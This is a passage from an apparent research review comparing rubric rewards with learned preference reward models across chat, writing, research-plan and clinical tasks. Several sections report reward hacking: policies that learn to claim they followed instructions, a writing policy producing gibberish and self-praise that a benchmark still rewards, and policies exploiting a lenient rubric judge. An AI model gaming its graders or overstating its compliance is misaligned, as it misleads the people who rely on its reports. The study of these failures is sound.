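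The generators trained on preference pairs did poorly outside chat. Yang and colleagues had Rubric-RM, Rubric-ARM and Rubric-ARROW write rubrics for nine sets of preference pairs, and the rubrics ranked 67.0%, 67.7% and 65.1% of the pairs correctly. Rubrics that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in a single attempt ranked 71.1% correctly. Compared with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the trained generators were slightly better on RM-Bench's chat questions and more than 12 points worse on its mathematics questions.

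This test puts the rubric generators at a disadvantage because it replaces their own judges with GPT-4.1-mini and weights every criterion equally. Rubric-ARROW came last in this test, although it beat Rubric-RM by 3 points in its own paper. Its rubrics may work well mainly with the judge it was trained alongside.

### Choosing the best of N answers

Best-of-N selection can reveal over-optimization without any training. A reward model selects the answer it scores highest from $N$ samples, and an independent scorer, the "oracle", grades the selected answers as $N$ grows. A fall in the oracle's grades suggests over-optimization.

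Jiang and colleagues ran this test on 100 prompts from WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. The oracle was a frontier model grading with WildBench's own rubrics, and the candidate it scored highest set the upper limit at each $N$. Picks by Skywork, a scalar model, began to get worse after $N = 8$, and so did picks by Rubric-RM, a rubric reward. Rubric-ARROW's picks stayed close to the upper limit. The results were published as a plot without a table of scores, so the exact size of either decline is not available.

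This is the most direct test of over-optimization that includes both kinds of reward. One learned rubric reward held up, but another failed at about the same point as the scalar model, so the results did not divide by reward type. The oracle also graded with a rubric, which may have helped Rubric-ARROW, and 100 prompts is a small sample.

The optimization pressure was also light. Selecting the best of $N$ answers moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.2 at $N = 8$. A reward that works for this kind of selection may still fail under reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to produce answers it would almost never have sampled before.

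### Answers that claim to comply

Such a failure occurred when Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Rubric-ARM's verdicts with GRPO. The policy's IFEval average fell from 77.0 to 73.8, and its accuracy on MulDimIF, another test of precise constraints, fell from 51.7% to 39.3%. Training with DPO instead raised the IFEval average to 80.3. The GRPO run would have looked successful from its uncorrected Arena-Hard win rate alone, which rose from 52.9 to 62.0. With style control, the win rate rose from 53.1 to 55.6.

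Training made the policy more likely to claim that it had followed the instructions. Of its 541 IFEval answers, 133 ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those included an explicit claim of this kind. The untrained policy made such a claim once. These counts come from the finished policies, so they don't show how quickly the behavior developed.

A judge that only reads can have trouble checking a claim like this. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a college recommendation in which the letter "p" appears at least 15 times. One answer has 16 and the other 13. Rubric-ARM wrote the correct criterion, but its judge preferred the answer with 13 in all three repeats, whichever answer came first. Liu and Wang's own system, ReVeR, lets the judge run a short Python program to count. Policies trained on its scores claimed compliance at most twice in 541 answers, and their IFEval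 averages rose.

Not all learned rubrics produce this habit, since the policy trained with Rubric-RM also made only one such claim. Liu and Wang didn't train a policy on a scalar reward, but Jiang and colleagues did, in a GRPO experiment that started from the same model. Their Skywork policy's IFEval average held steady at 77.9. Across these two separate experiments, the worst loss in instruction following came from a rubric reward.

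ReVeR also found that rewarding its rubric generator for ranking the preferred answer higher moved the rubrics away from those that experts had written. The generator had first learned to write criteria from the prompt alone, with preference labels used only to filter the training examples. After Liu and Wang trained it further with the ranking reward, average accuracy on preference benchmarks rose from 68.1% to 69.1%. On instruction-following prompts, however, the F1 score for matching the experts' criteria fell from 46.3 to 38.1, and the share of hard rules fell from 66% to 53%. Generic qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish.

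The cause is probably the way ties are handled. If both answers in a pair are in Spanish, a rule about Spanish doesn't help to rank them, and the generator gets no reward for a tie. A rule about a graded quality nearly always separates the two. But a policy in training can drift into errors that neither recorded answer made, and a rubric without the relevant rule can't penalize them. So far this problem is hypothetical, since the policies trained with the two versions of ReVeR scored about the same overall. The original version was half a point ahead under DPO, and the retrained one was 0.8 points ahead under GRPO.

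## Writing: rubrics and learned preferences compared

An instruction to write in Spanish gives a judge a clear rule to check. A request for a ghost story gives few such rules, and yes/no questions can't capture much of what makes the story good, such as originality or voice. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) read 50 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum and found that the more popular ones often had an unexpected twist or a clever punchline. Grammatical errors, which are easy to check, generally didn't distinguish the more popular story from the other. A rubric writer can ask for a twist but can't say in advance which twist will work.

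Preference data captures readers' reactions without anyone having to define them, but it also captures their preference for longer stories. In the Reddit data, the more popular story was the longer one in 65% of pairs. A reward model trained on about a million pairs, with no correction for length, learned to prefer the longer story in most cases. Readers also disagree, which limits how well any single score can predict their choices.

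### How well judges predict readers' choices

In LitBench's online study, readers chose the story that a preference reward model ranked highest 57% of the time and the one it ranked lowest 41% of the time. The readers were 46 crowd workers in the US and UK, and 10 to 13 of them judged each pair. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had written 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the margin was modest even though each pair came from opposite ends of the ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge, did no better than chance.

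The same reward model did much better on LitBench's main test, where it picked the story with more upvotes in 78% of 2,480 pairs of human-written stories. That test is easier in one way, because a total of many votes is more predictable than one person's choice. The crowd workers' result is probably the better guide to how the reward model would perform in training, because a policy in training also produces many similar machine-written stories.

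Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, required a clear difference in upvotes between the two stories in each pair, and used only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, so that it hadn't had longer to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs by length. After training on 43,827 pairs prepared in the same way, a Bradley–Terry model and a judge that directly names the better story both reached 78% accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 73% without that training. Teaching the trained judge to reason before giving its verdict lowered its accuracy to 72%.

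WritingPreferenceBench seems to point the other way. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built it from 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of machine-written texts, including fiction, poetry and advertising copy. They removed texts with clear errors and pairs with large differences in length. Eleven trained annotators scored the texts from 0 to 3, and a pair counted only if at least two of its three annotators agreed on the better text. Scalar reward models averaged 52.7% accuracy on these pairs, and prompted judges averaged 53.9%. The three judges trained to reason averaged about 65% across both languages. The headline figure of 81.8% is the result for one of them in English.

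The scalar average is also unreliable. One of the four models, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics, and its English results match those of a Skywork model exactly in seven of the eight genres, so at least one set probably contains a copying error. Without AceMath and the Skywork model's matching English results, the average is 54.9%. The researchers call the scalar models statistically indistinguishable from chance, but one of them got 62.6% of the English pairs right, which would almost never happen by chance with 1,200 pairs. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on only 42% of the Chinese pairs, which is too far below half to be the result of guessing, so its preferences must have differed systematically from theirs.

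Ying and colleagues also emphasize that models' accuracy varies widely between genres, with one scalar model scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another 81.8%. Nearly all the published scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that it was tested on only 11 pairs. If so, the two models got 2 and 9 pairs right, and the variation is mostly noise.

Differences in training data probably explain most of the conflict between the two benchmarks. LitBench's Bradley–Terry model was trained on data from the same forum as LitBench's test set, whereas the scalar models on WritingPreferenceBench were general-purpose or built for another task. Results on two Chinese test sets in *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fit this explanation. Its scalar reward model, trained on 200,000 pairs including 30,000 about writing, beat two general scalar models by 6 to 9 points on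 both sets, although the general models scored higher on RewardBench.

Specialist training helps reasoning judges too. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the screenwriters' choice in both presentation orders on only about 1,400 of them. The researchers trained a judge first on those pairs, with Gemini's reasoning attached, and then on the remaining pairs and others on which several large models agreed. The judge reached 68% on 500 new pairs.

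| Test set and source of labels | Pairs | Scalar, trained on similar writing | Scalar, other training data | Best prompted judge | Trained reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench, Reddit votes | 2,480 | 78 | – | 73 | 72 |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English, 4 annotators | 1,200 | – | 47–63 | 69 | 57–82 |
| WritingPreferenceBench, Chinese, 7 annotators | 600 | – | 51–56 | 63 | 50–73 |
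| Writing-Zero, cultural and creative, in-house | 1,036 | 65 | 56–57 | 53 | 58 |
| Writing-Zero, everyday messages, in-house | 831 | 63 | 54–56 | 47 | 55 |
| Rewarding Creativity, screenwriters | 500 | – | – | – | 68 |

(All scores are percentages of pairs. Ranges cover the models tested.)

None of these judges was given the kind of rubric used in training, which has separate criteria and weights for each prompt. The table therefore shows how hard the task is for a model that scores or compares whole texts, but not how much a written rubric would help.

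### Writing-Zero: a scalar reward model against a judge with principles

None of these writing experiments had readers compare two policies that differed only in whether a written rubric or a Bradley–Terry model supplied the reward. Writing-Zero comes closest. On 166 test cases, human evaluators judged the policy trained with a principle-guided judge better than the one trained with a scalar reward 28 times, worse 18 times, and about the same 120 times. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly one time in five. The same evaluation found a clear gain over the starting policy (47 better, 13 worse), so it could detect a large difference.

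The principle-guided judge reads a request and two answers, writes principles suited to them, criticizes both answers, and scores each from 0 to 10. This resembles implicit aggregation with a rubric, except that the judge writes the rubric itself and can change it from one pair to the next. Jia and colleagues trained the judge from Qwen3-32B-Base on about 10,000 labelled pairs they had selected with their scalar reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the first example critiques.

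The training algorithm changed along with the reward, so any difference between the policies could come from either change. The scalar runs used GRPO. The other runs used a variant that picks one answer from the group at random as a reference, then gives each answer +1 if the judge scores it above the reference and −1 otherwise.

One of the two automatic measures was WritingBench. A later paper, *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026), describes it as a benchmark of 1,000 requests in six domains, from academic writing and finance to literature and advertising. A critic model with 7 billion parameters scores each answer by criteria written for that request. The second measure was an in-house set of 211 requests. A separate scalar reward model, trained on human preferences between answers to those same requests, scored the answers.

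| Policy | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| – trained with the scalar reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| – trained with the principle-guided judge | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| In-house fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| – trained with the scalar reward model | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| – trained with the principle-guided judge | 8.68 | 3.93 |

For both starting points, WritingBench ranks the scalar-trained policies higher and the in-house scorer ranks the principle-trained policies higher. One would expect the reverse, because WritingBench uses written criteria and the in-house scorer is a scalar reward model.

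For the runs that began with the base model, the in-house score is more believable than the WritingBench score. The researchers noticed early in training that some of the scalar-trained policy's answers had turned into "gibberish", yet this policy got the highest WritingBench score in the table, which they attribute to reward hacking. The policy also spent 22% of its average answer explaining how well it had met the request, compared with 4% for the principle-trained policy. WritingBench rated such answers above competent ones, so its score alone can't show that a policy writes better.

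The gap on the in-house test was much smaller when training began from the fine-tuned model (0.24 points instead of 1.01). Human evaluators compared only the two policies trained from that model, not the pair trained from the base model, where the scalar reward did the most visible damage. Their slight preference is consistent with the in-house scores. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a scalar reward can fail badly when training starts from a base model, but weak evidence that readers would notice much difference after ordinary fine-tuning.

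The scalar reward model predicted preferences better than the principle-guided judge on both Chinese test sets, by 7 and 8 points, so accuracy doesn't explain the failure. As with the checklists, the more accurate predictor was not clearly the better reward for training.

A policy trained on Rubric-ARM's verdicts also learned to claim that it had followed instructions, so self-praise isn't unique to scalar rewards. But self-praise doesn't always raise the score under a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether an answer gains by naming a rubric item, and the gain on its writing rubric was 1.3, which was within the margin of error.

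Two 2026 experiments also compared a scalar reward with a more explicit one. Li and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter storytelling model with their reasoning judge, which compares two stories along several dimensions without a fixed rubric. They report that the model wrote significantly better stories than their baselines, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and a policy trained with GRPO on a Bradley–Terry model. The other experiment, OpenRS, used benchmarks that mostly tested skills other than writing. Jia and colleagues also claim that the OpenRS policy writes with more emotion and takes clearer stances, but they support this only with selected examples.

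### Readers compare a rubric-trained storyteller with its base model

Human readers clearly preferred a rubric-trained model's stories to those of the model it started from. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, with the order randomized, and chose the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If no one declared a tie, κ is about 0.53, well above the 0.22 for clinicians in the MeditronFO work. Stories may be no harder to agree on than medical answers when one model is clearly better.

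The policy was Qwen3-4B, and the training judge was a frozen copy of the same model, so the rewards did not depend on a larger model's judgments. The judge compared every pair of stories in a group of eight on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. Training began with one criterion and added another every 100 steps. The newest criterion got half the weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest.

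The main baselines were other rubric rewards, so the experiment doesn't test whether a preference reward model would have done better. It does show how best to apply criteria to fiction. These are win rates against the untrained policy on FictionBench, with GPT-5.2 as the judge:

| | Stories scored one at a time | Stories compared in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
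| Criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Each evaluation used only 40 pairs of stories, each judged seven times, so the 4-point difference in the right-hand column could easily be noise. The advantage of comparing stories in pairs is more convincing because it appears in both rows, at 12 and 18 points, and again on a second writing benchmark. On HealthBench, pairwise comparison added only 1.2 points when criteria were introduced gradually. Motwani and colleagues explain that a judge can check directly whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, while "a clear plot structure" is a matter of degree. *UniCreative* (2026) also favors pairwise judging, arguing that a score such as 8/10 is ambiguous without a comparison.

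Rubrics therefore seem better suited to writing than the yes/no format suggests, as long as the judge uses the criteria to compare stories. Using them this way also makes the rubric reward more like a learned preference reward, because the judge is then giving preferences, though on only one named quality at a time.

Rubric scores and overall preference can still diverge. On the second benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained policy's writing to the base model's 59.2% of the time but gave it a slightly lower rubric score (40.0 against 40.8). GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 rated the trained policy higher on both measures. Claude's rubric scores alone would not have shown the improvement.

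### Writer-R1: inductive rubrics against rubrics written in one call

Four experts, blind to which model wrote each answer, scored Writer-R1's two policies well above the models they started from. The average score rose from 0.546 to 0.708 for the 4-billion-parameter policy and from 0.592 to 0.741 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The experts used WritingBench's own criteria, so they were checking the benchmark's scoring more than judging the writing freely. They didn't score the policy trained on simpler rubrics, and the project's best-known number comes from the comparison with that policy.

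That number is a margin of 0.097 on WritingBench, on a scale from 0 to 1, between two ways of writing rubrics. It compares rubrics with rubrics and has no bearing on whether either would beat a preference reward model. In the simpler method, Qwen3-32B writes the whole rubric in one call. In the inductive method, it works in stages:

- It proposes 15 to 20 qualities to assess, at least half of them specific to the request.
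- It merges overlapping proposals and drops minor ones, leaving 5 to 8.
- In a separate call for each remaining quality, it describes 5 to 8 levels of performance, each worth two consecutive scores.

Without the merging step, an answer could earn credit several times for the same quality. But the last step introduces weights that nobody chose. The reward is the total score divided by the maximum possible, so a quality with eight levels can earn 16 points and one with five levels only 10. The first counts 60% more just because the model described more levels. The inductive method also takes 7 to 10 calls per rubric, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

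Each rubric had three uses. Qwen3-32B wrote five answers to each of 15,000 requests, and the rubric picked out the best one for supervised fine-tuning. On about 4,000 other requests, the rubric supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, again with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The policy also saw the rubric alongside the request, both in training and on the benchmark, where a small trained model called RubricGen-4B wrote it. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter policy:

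| Training | WritingBench | Literature and art |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B) | 0.681 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning without rubrics in the prompt | 0.725 | 0.66 |
| One-call rubrics, fine-tuning | 0.719 | 0.65 |
| One-call rubrics, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.766 | 0.78 |
| Inductive rubrics, fine-tuning | 0.816 | 0.77 |
| Inductive rubrics, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.863 | 0.84 |

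The whole 0.097 margin is present after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning then adds 0.047 with either kind of rubric. The result therefore supports using inductive rubrics to choose example answers and guide the writer, but it is not evidence that they make a better reward. In literature and art, the domain closest to creative writing, reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between the two methods from 0.12 to 0.06.

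Showing the rubric to the policy probably accounts for much of the margin. WritingBench scores answers by criteria written for each request, so a model that sees a good guess at those criteria has an advantage. Zhao and colleagues found that rubrics can raise a model's scores without training it. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 0.796 when it answered directly and 0.864 when it could revise its drafts using feedback based on RubricGen-4B's rubrics. A run in which both trained policies answered without a rubric in the prompt would show how much of the 0.097 margin was learned.

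The improvement over the starting models is better supported than the rankings against other models. Like the experts, all four language models that rescored the answers rated both policies above their starting models. But the 4-billion-parameter policy's lead in literature and art over LongWriter-Zero, a specialized 32-billion-parameter writing model, depends on the judge. WritingBench's critic scored the policy higher, 0.84 to 0.79, Kimi-K2 scored the two almost equally, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GLM-5.1 both scored LongWriter-Zero higher.

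## Research plans and other answers judged by people

Nobody can quickly check a research plan, because the real test is to carry it out. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model to write such plans. Experts then spent 225 hours comparing the trained model's plans with those it wrote before this training.

### Goals and rubrics extracted from papers

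The training data come from published papers. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick reads each paper and picks out up to three insights. For each insight, it writes a research goal describing the problem the researchers faced before they had the insight, 15 criteria for a valid plan, and a summary of the paper's own solution. Claude 4 Sonnet cuts the list to 10 criteria and keeps the best goal from each paper.

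One goal is to improve the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. Half of the criteria for this goal restate its requirements, such as working without human intervention. The others come from the paper, such as a rule for when to stop revising the documentation.

The policy is Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the training judge is a frozen copy of the same model. The judge sees the criteria and the reference solution, but the policy doesn't, so judging a plan is easier than writing one. For each criterion, the judge lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violates. The guidelines cover qualities such as specific detail, sound justification and low cost. A criterion counts as met only if the judge finds no violations, and the reward is

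$$r = \frac{\text{criteria met}}{\text{all criteria}} - \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the plan exceeds 750 words or breaks the format} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Goel and colleagues added the word limit because plans grew much longer in early runs. The limit also makes their human comparison less vulnerable to length bias than most results on rubric rewards.

In tests with a smaller policy, training with both the general guidelines and the paper-specific criteria worked better than training with either alone. Claude judged that plans met 12.0% of the criteria before training and 29.7% after training with both. Training with only the general guidelines reached 20.9%, and training with only the paper-specific criteria reached 19.8%.

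### What the experts preferred

The 25 experts ranged from graduate students to senior practitioners in machine learning. Three experts compared two plans, labeled A and B, for each of 100 goals drawn from leading conference papers, with 45 minutes for each comparison. They chose the better plan on each of five qualities and scored both from 1 to 10 for usefulness to an average graduate student.

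| Quality | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 70.0% |
| Meets the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. According to the paper's abstract, experts preferred the trained model for 70% of goals, but in the results section 70% is the share of individual judgments, with a margin of 5.3 points.

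On the goals where all three experts agreed, the trained policy won 31 to 2. This adds little to the 70% result. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained policy's plan, we would expect about 34 unanimous wins ($0.7^3$) and 3 unanimous losses ($0.3^3$) in 100 goals. The overall preference is clear, but the experts may have agreed very little about which goals the training had helped with.

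The plans scored low on feasibility because they became more complicated. The training judge was poor at assessing cost. During training, its ratings for cost and effort rose, while those from Claude, a stronger model, fell. The experts confirmed the weakness that Claude's ratings had shown.

During a pilot, the researchers caught an annotator using a language model. They then hid instructions in white text in the guidelines to catch anyone who pasted the document into a model. One hidden line asked for an odd phrase in the written justification.

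After comparing the plans, the experts also rated the criteria, giving them an average of 4.3 out of 5 for importance and judging 84% to be at least necessary for a good plan. These ratings are good evidence for automatic extraction, but they don't show that the lists were complete or precise. *ClinAlign* (2026) found that policies trained with physician-edited medical rubrics scored higher on benchmarks than policies trained with the unedited drafts.

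The experts also judged that the trained policy's plans met 79.8% of the criteria, up from 73.8%. When most experts considered a criterion met, frontier models marked it as met only 22–49% of the time. Much of the difference probably comes from partly met criteria, which the experts tended to accept despite instructions to be strict.

### Stronger graders and other fields

The training judge's scores rose throughout training. Claude's scores also rose, but began to diverge from the judge's at around step 120, and later plans contained more superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues suspect that this detail led the training judge to score the plans too highly. They used Claude's scores to choose the version from step 100, which the experts then saw. The 70% result therefore supports self-grading when a stronger model's scores are used to decide when to stop, but it doesn't show that people would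 have liked the later plans.

Experts judged only machine learning plans. For medicine and for recent preprints from eight quantitative subjects, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet graded the plans with rubrics. These are the average percentages of criteria met, calculated from the three judges' published scores:

| Policy trained on | Machine learning goals | Medical goals | Preprint goals |
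|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting policy) | 25.6 | 39.6 | 27.3 |
| Machine learning | 31.4 | 41.2 | 31.2 |
| Medicine | 29.8 | 45.0 | 32.1 |
| Preprints | – | 40.9 | 30.6 |

(The blank cell replaces scores identical to the same policy's preprint scores for all three judges, which is probably a copying error.)

Training transferred unevenly between domains. Medical training raised the score on machine learning goals by 4.2 points, almost three quarters of the gain from training on machine learning itself. Machine learning training added only 1.6 points on medical goals, and Gemini's score didn't change. The medical policy also beat the preprint policy on preprints. Goel and colleagues suggest that preprints make poorer training data because they haven't passed peer review. The medical policy also trained for 140 steps instead of 100, which may explain some of its lead.

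The same three models also compared whole plans without a rubric. These are the percentages of comparisons in which each judge preferred the policy trained in that field to the starting policy:

| Goals | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 62.2 | 80.0 | 51.8 |
| Medicine | 60.7 | 69.1 | 28.5 |
| Preprints | 55.9 | 64.8 | 29.3 |

Claude's two evaluations of the medical plans conflict. Its rubric-based score rose from 38.8 to 43.5 after training, but without rubrics it preferred the trained policy's plan in only 28.5% of comparisons. On the machine learning plans, GPT-5 matched the experts' majority choice 75% of the time, Gemini 74% and Claude 50%. Claude's lower agreement is a reason to trust its overall preferences less, but no experts checked whether the same holds for medicine. Outside machine learning, there is therefore good evidence that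 the plans met more of the criteria after training, but weaker evidence that their overall quality improved.

### Clinicians' comparisons

Clinicians have also preferred a rubric-trained policy to the model it started from. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on consultations with simulated patients, each up to 60 messages long. The reward came from a rubric covering diagnosis, management, communication and other skills, with penalties for safety failures. In a blinded comparison of 97 cases, board-certified clinicians preferred the trained agent 87.6% of the time. It won 90.7% of the comparisons on gathering information and 75.3% on the suitability of the management plan. These results reflect both the rubric and the practice on whole consultations, which a preference reward model could also have scored.

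Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, worked with hospital records. A model that could see a patient's whole stay wrote a question about one moment in it, along with a rubric based on what the care team did next. The policy, Qwen3-8B, saw only the record up to that moment. Four physicians then compared the finished model with others, without knowing which model had written which answer:

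| Finished model compared with | Orthopaedic surgeons | Family physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |

The surgeons and family physicians judged different cases, but their comments suggest they also wanted different things. The surgeons valued exhaustive answers, and one described missing something as negligence. The family physicians wanted the answer first and fewer unnecessary tests. The finished model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5, so a preference for thoroughness would have helped it.

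These win rates are also weak evidence about the rubric reward. After GRPO, the researchers merged the trained model's weights with those of the original. On their own benchmark, GRPO raised the score from 75.3% to 78.0%, and merging then raised it to 84.9%. The physicians judged only the merged model, so it is unknown how much of their preference came from the rubric training.

Experts can also check the reward itself. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR^2*, had three of them do so for a method that deals with criteria on which the judge keeps changing its mind. The method judges each criterion $K$ times per answer and estimates $\varphi$, the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same answer. The share of variation in the average verdict that reflects real differences between answers is then

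$$\rho = \frac{K\varphi}{1+(K-1)\varphi}$$

The method drops a criterion from the reward unless $\rho$ is likely enough to be at least one half. With the five judgments in the main experiments, a $\rho$ of one half corresponds to a correlation of 1/6. The experts assessed 100 samples drawn during training on HealthBench and 100 on PRBench. With each of four judge models, the filtered reward signals agreed with the experts more than 95% of the time. Agreement was 11 to 26 points higher than for the unfiltered signals on HealthBench and 14 to 24 points higher on PRBench. Filtering also raised the trained policies' HealthBench scores by 3.5 to 4.6 points. The experts' assessments are evidence that filtering makes the reward more accurate, but they don't show whether people prefer the resulting answers.

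In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), three evaluators compared 30 pairs of research reports from two rubric-trained models. They preferred the model trained on rubrics grounded in evidence, most clearly for its factual support.

### Lay annotators and the full hybrid reward

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small check with non-experts. The reward averages a rubric score, a single overall score, and the results of short programs that test exact requirements such as length. The weight on the overall score falls steadily to zero during training. The policy was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the 150 prompts came in equal parts from Arena-Hard and two writing benchmarks. Three internally recruited annotators saw each pair of answers in random order without knowing which came from the trained policy. Four language models judged the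 same pairs in both orders.

| Majority verdict | Trained policy better | Tie | Untrained policy better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 76 (50.7%) | 61 (40.7%) | 13 (8.7%) |
| Four models | 95 (63.3%) | 35 (23.3%) | 20 (13.3%) |

The annotators declared more ties than the models, but when they had a preference, they favoured the trained policy about as often (85% against 83%). The published totals don't show how often the two majorities agreed on the same prompt. They could have matched on at most 124 of the 150 prompts, and the true number may be much lower. The annotators' verdicts support the direction of the benchmark gains but can't validate the models' judgments of individual answers.

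In the same work, Weng and colleagues directly compared the two kinds of reward, though only on automatic tests. They trained the policy with Skywork-Reward-V2 and, separately, with the rubric score alone, keeping the prompts and training settings the same.

| Training reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 |
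| Rubric only | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 |

The rubric policy was far better at following IFEval's precise instructions, while the other two results were close. The Skywork policy scored slightly higher on WritingBench, even though that benchmark grades with written criteria. As in the medical experiment of Zhang and colleagues, the rubric reward relied on larger models. GPT-5 wrote the criteria and a 35-billion-parameter model applied them, while Skywork has 8 billion parameters. The annotators never saw the Skywork policy's answers.

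### The missing blind comparison

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have had physicians, scientists or lay readers blindly compare a policy trained on written rubrics with an otherwise identical one trained on a preference reward model. Writing-Zero comes closest. The studies of research plans, research reports, clinical answers and everyday prompts compare a rubric-trained policy with its starting model or with another rubric-trained policy. They show that people often like the results of rubric training, but a preference reward model might have produced the same improvement or a larger one.

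In medicine, a vote by physicians wouldn't fully settle which reward produces better answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analysed 26,804 blinded preferences and more than 376,000 rubric ratings from over 736 clinicians, covering 13 models, and concludes that pairwise preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. A useful comparison of the two rewards would therefore need separate safety ratings as well as overall preferences.

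The expert time required is another obstacle, because two trained policies may differ much less than a trained policy and an untrained one. If experts truly preferred one policy 55% of the time, a study would need about 780 independent judgments for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. At 45 minutes per judgment, as in the study of research plans, that is nearly 600 hours.

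## Medical and scientific answers regraded by stronger judges

Expert comparisons take too long to repeat throughout training, so researchers often use stronger models to check whether a rising rubric reward reflects better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed work of this kind, distinguishes rubric reward errors caused by a training judge misapplying the criteria from those caused by a rubric leaving out something important.

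Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts from RubricHub, a large dataset of prompts with rubrics written by language models. In each field, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and an otherwise identical run used a stronger one, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. Three reference judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers.

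Before training, the researchers compared both training judges with the majority verdict of the reference judges. GPT-4o-mini disagreed on 17% of the medical criteria and 24% of the science criteria, usually because it was too generous. In science, it gave undeserved credit on 19.8% of all criteria and withheld deserved credit on 4.4%. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on about 8% in both fields.

### Credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet

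To see whether the policy learns to exploit these mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues track an *exploitation rate*. It covers the criteria that the training judge newly credits during one stretch of training:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject}}{\text{all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose the training judge credits four of ten criteria at one checkpoint, and the same four plus three more at the next. If all the reference judges reject two of those three, the exploitation rate is 2/3, or 67%.

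| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rises from 39% to 65% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rates under GPT-4o-mini were high from the first checkpoint, when the policy had little time to learn the judge's weaknesses, so those early rates probably reflect ordinary judge error on borderline criteria. The rise is better evidence of exploitation, but it could also occur because the policy runs out of real improvements. The judge's mistakes would then make up a larger share of the new credits even if the policy did nothing to cause them.

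That explanation doesn't predict a fall in quality, but in medicine the reference judges' score fell from 37.9% at step 250 to 36.0% at step 450 while the training reward kept rising. In science, the score fell only from 35.7% to 35.3% over the same period, so the case for active exploitation is weaker there. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

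HealthBench shows a similar decline. On 1,000 conversations, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 21.4% to a peak of 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. The paper describes this loss as a quarter of the gain, but it is 19% based on the published scores. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450. The policy trained with the better judge improved for longer and peaked higher, but the one trained with the weaker judge still finished well above its starting score.

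Most of the undeserved credits came from a few recurring mistakes:

- The judge gave full credit for part of a compound criterion. For instance, it accepted several named examples when the criterion required at least three, each with an explanation.
- It treated something that an answer merely implied as if the answer had stated it.
- It accepted a related concept, or a passage on the right topic, in place of the specific claim that the criterion required.

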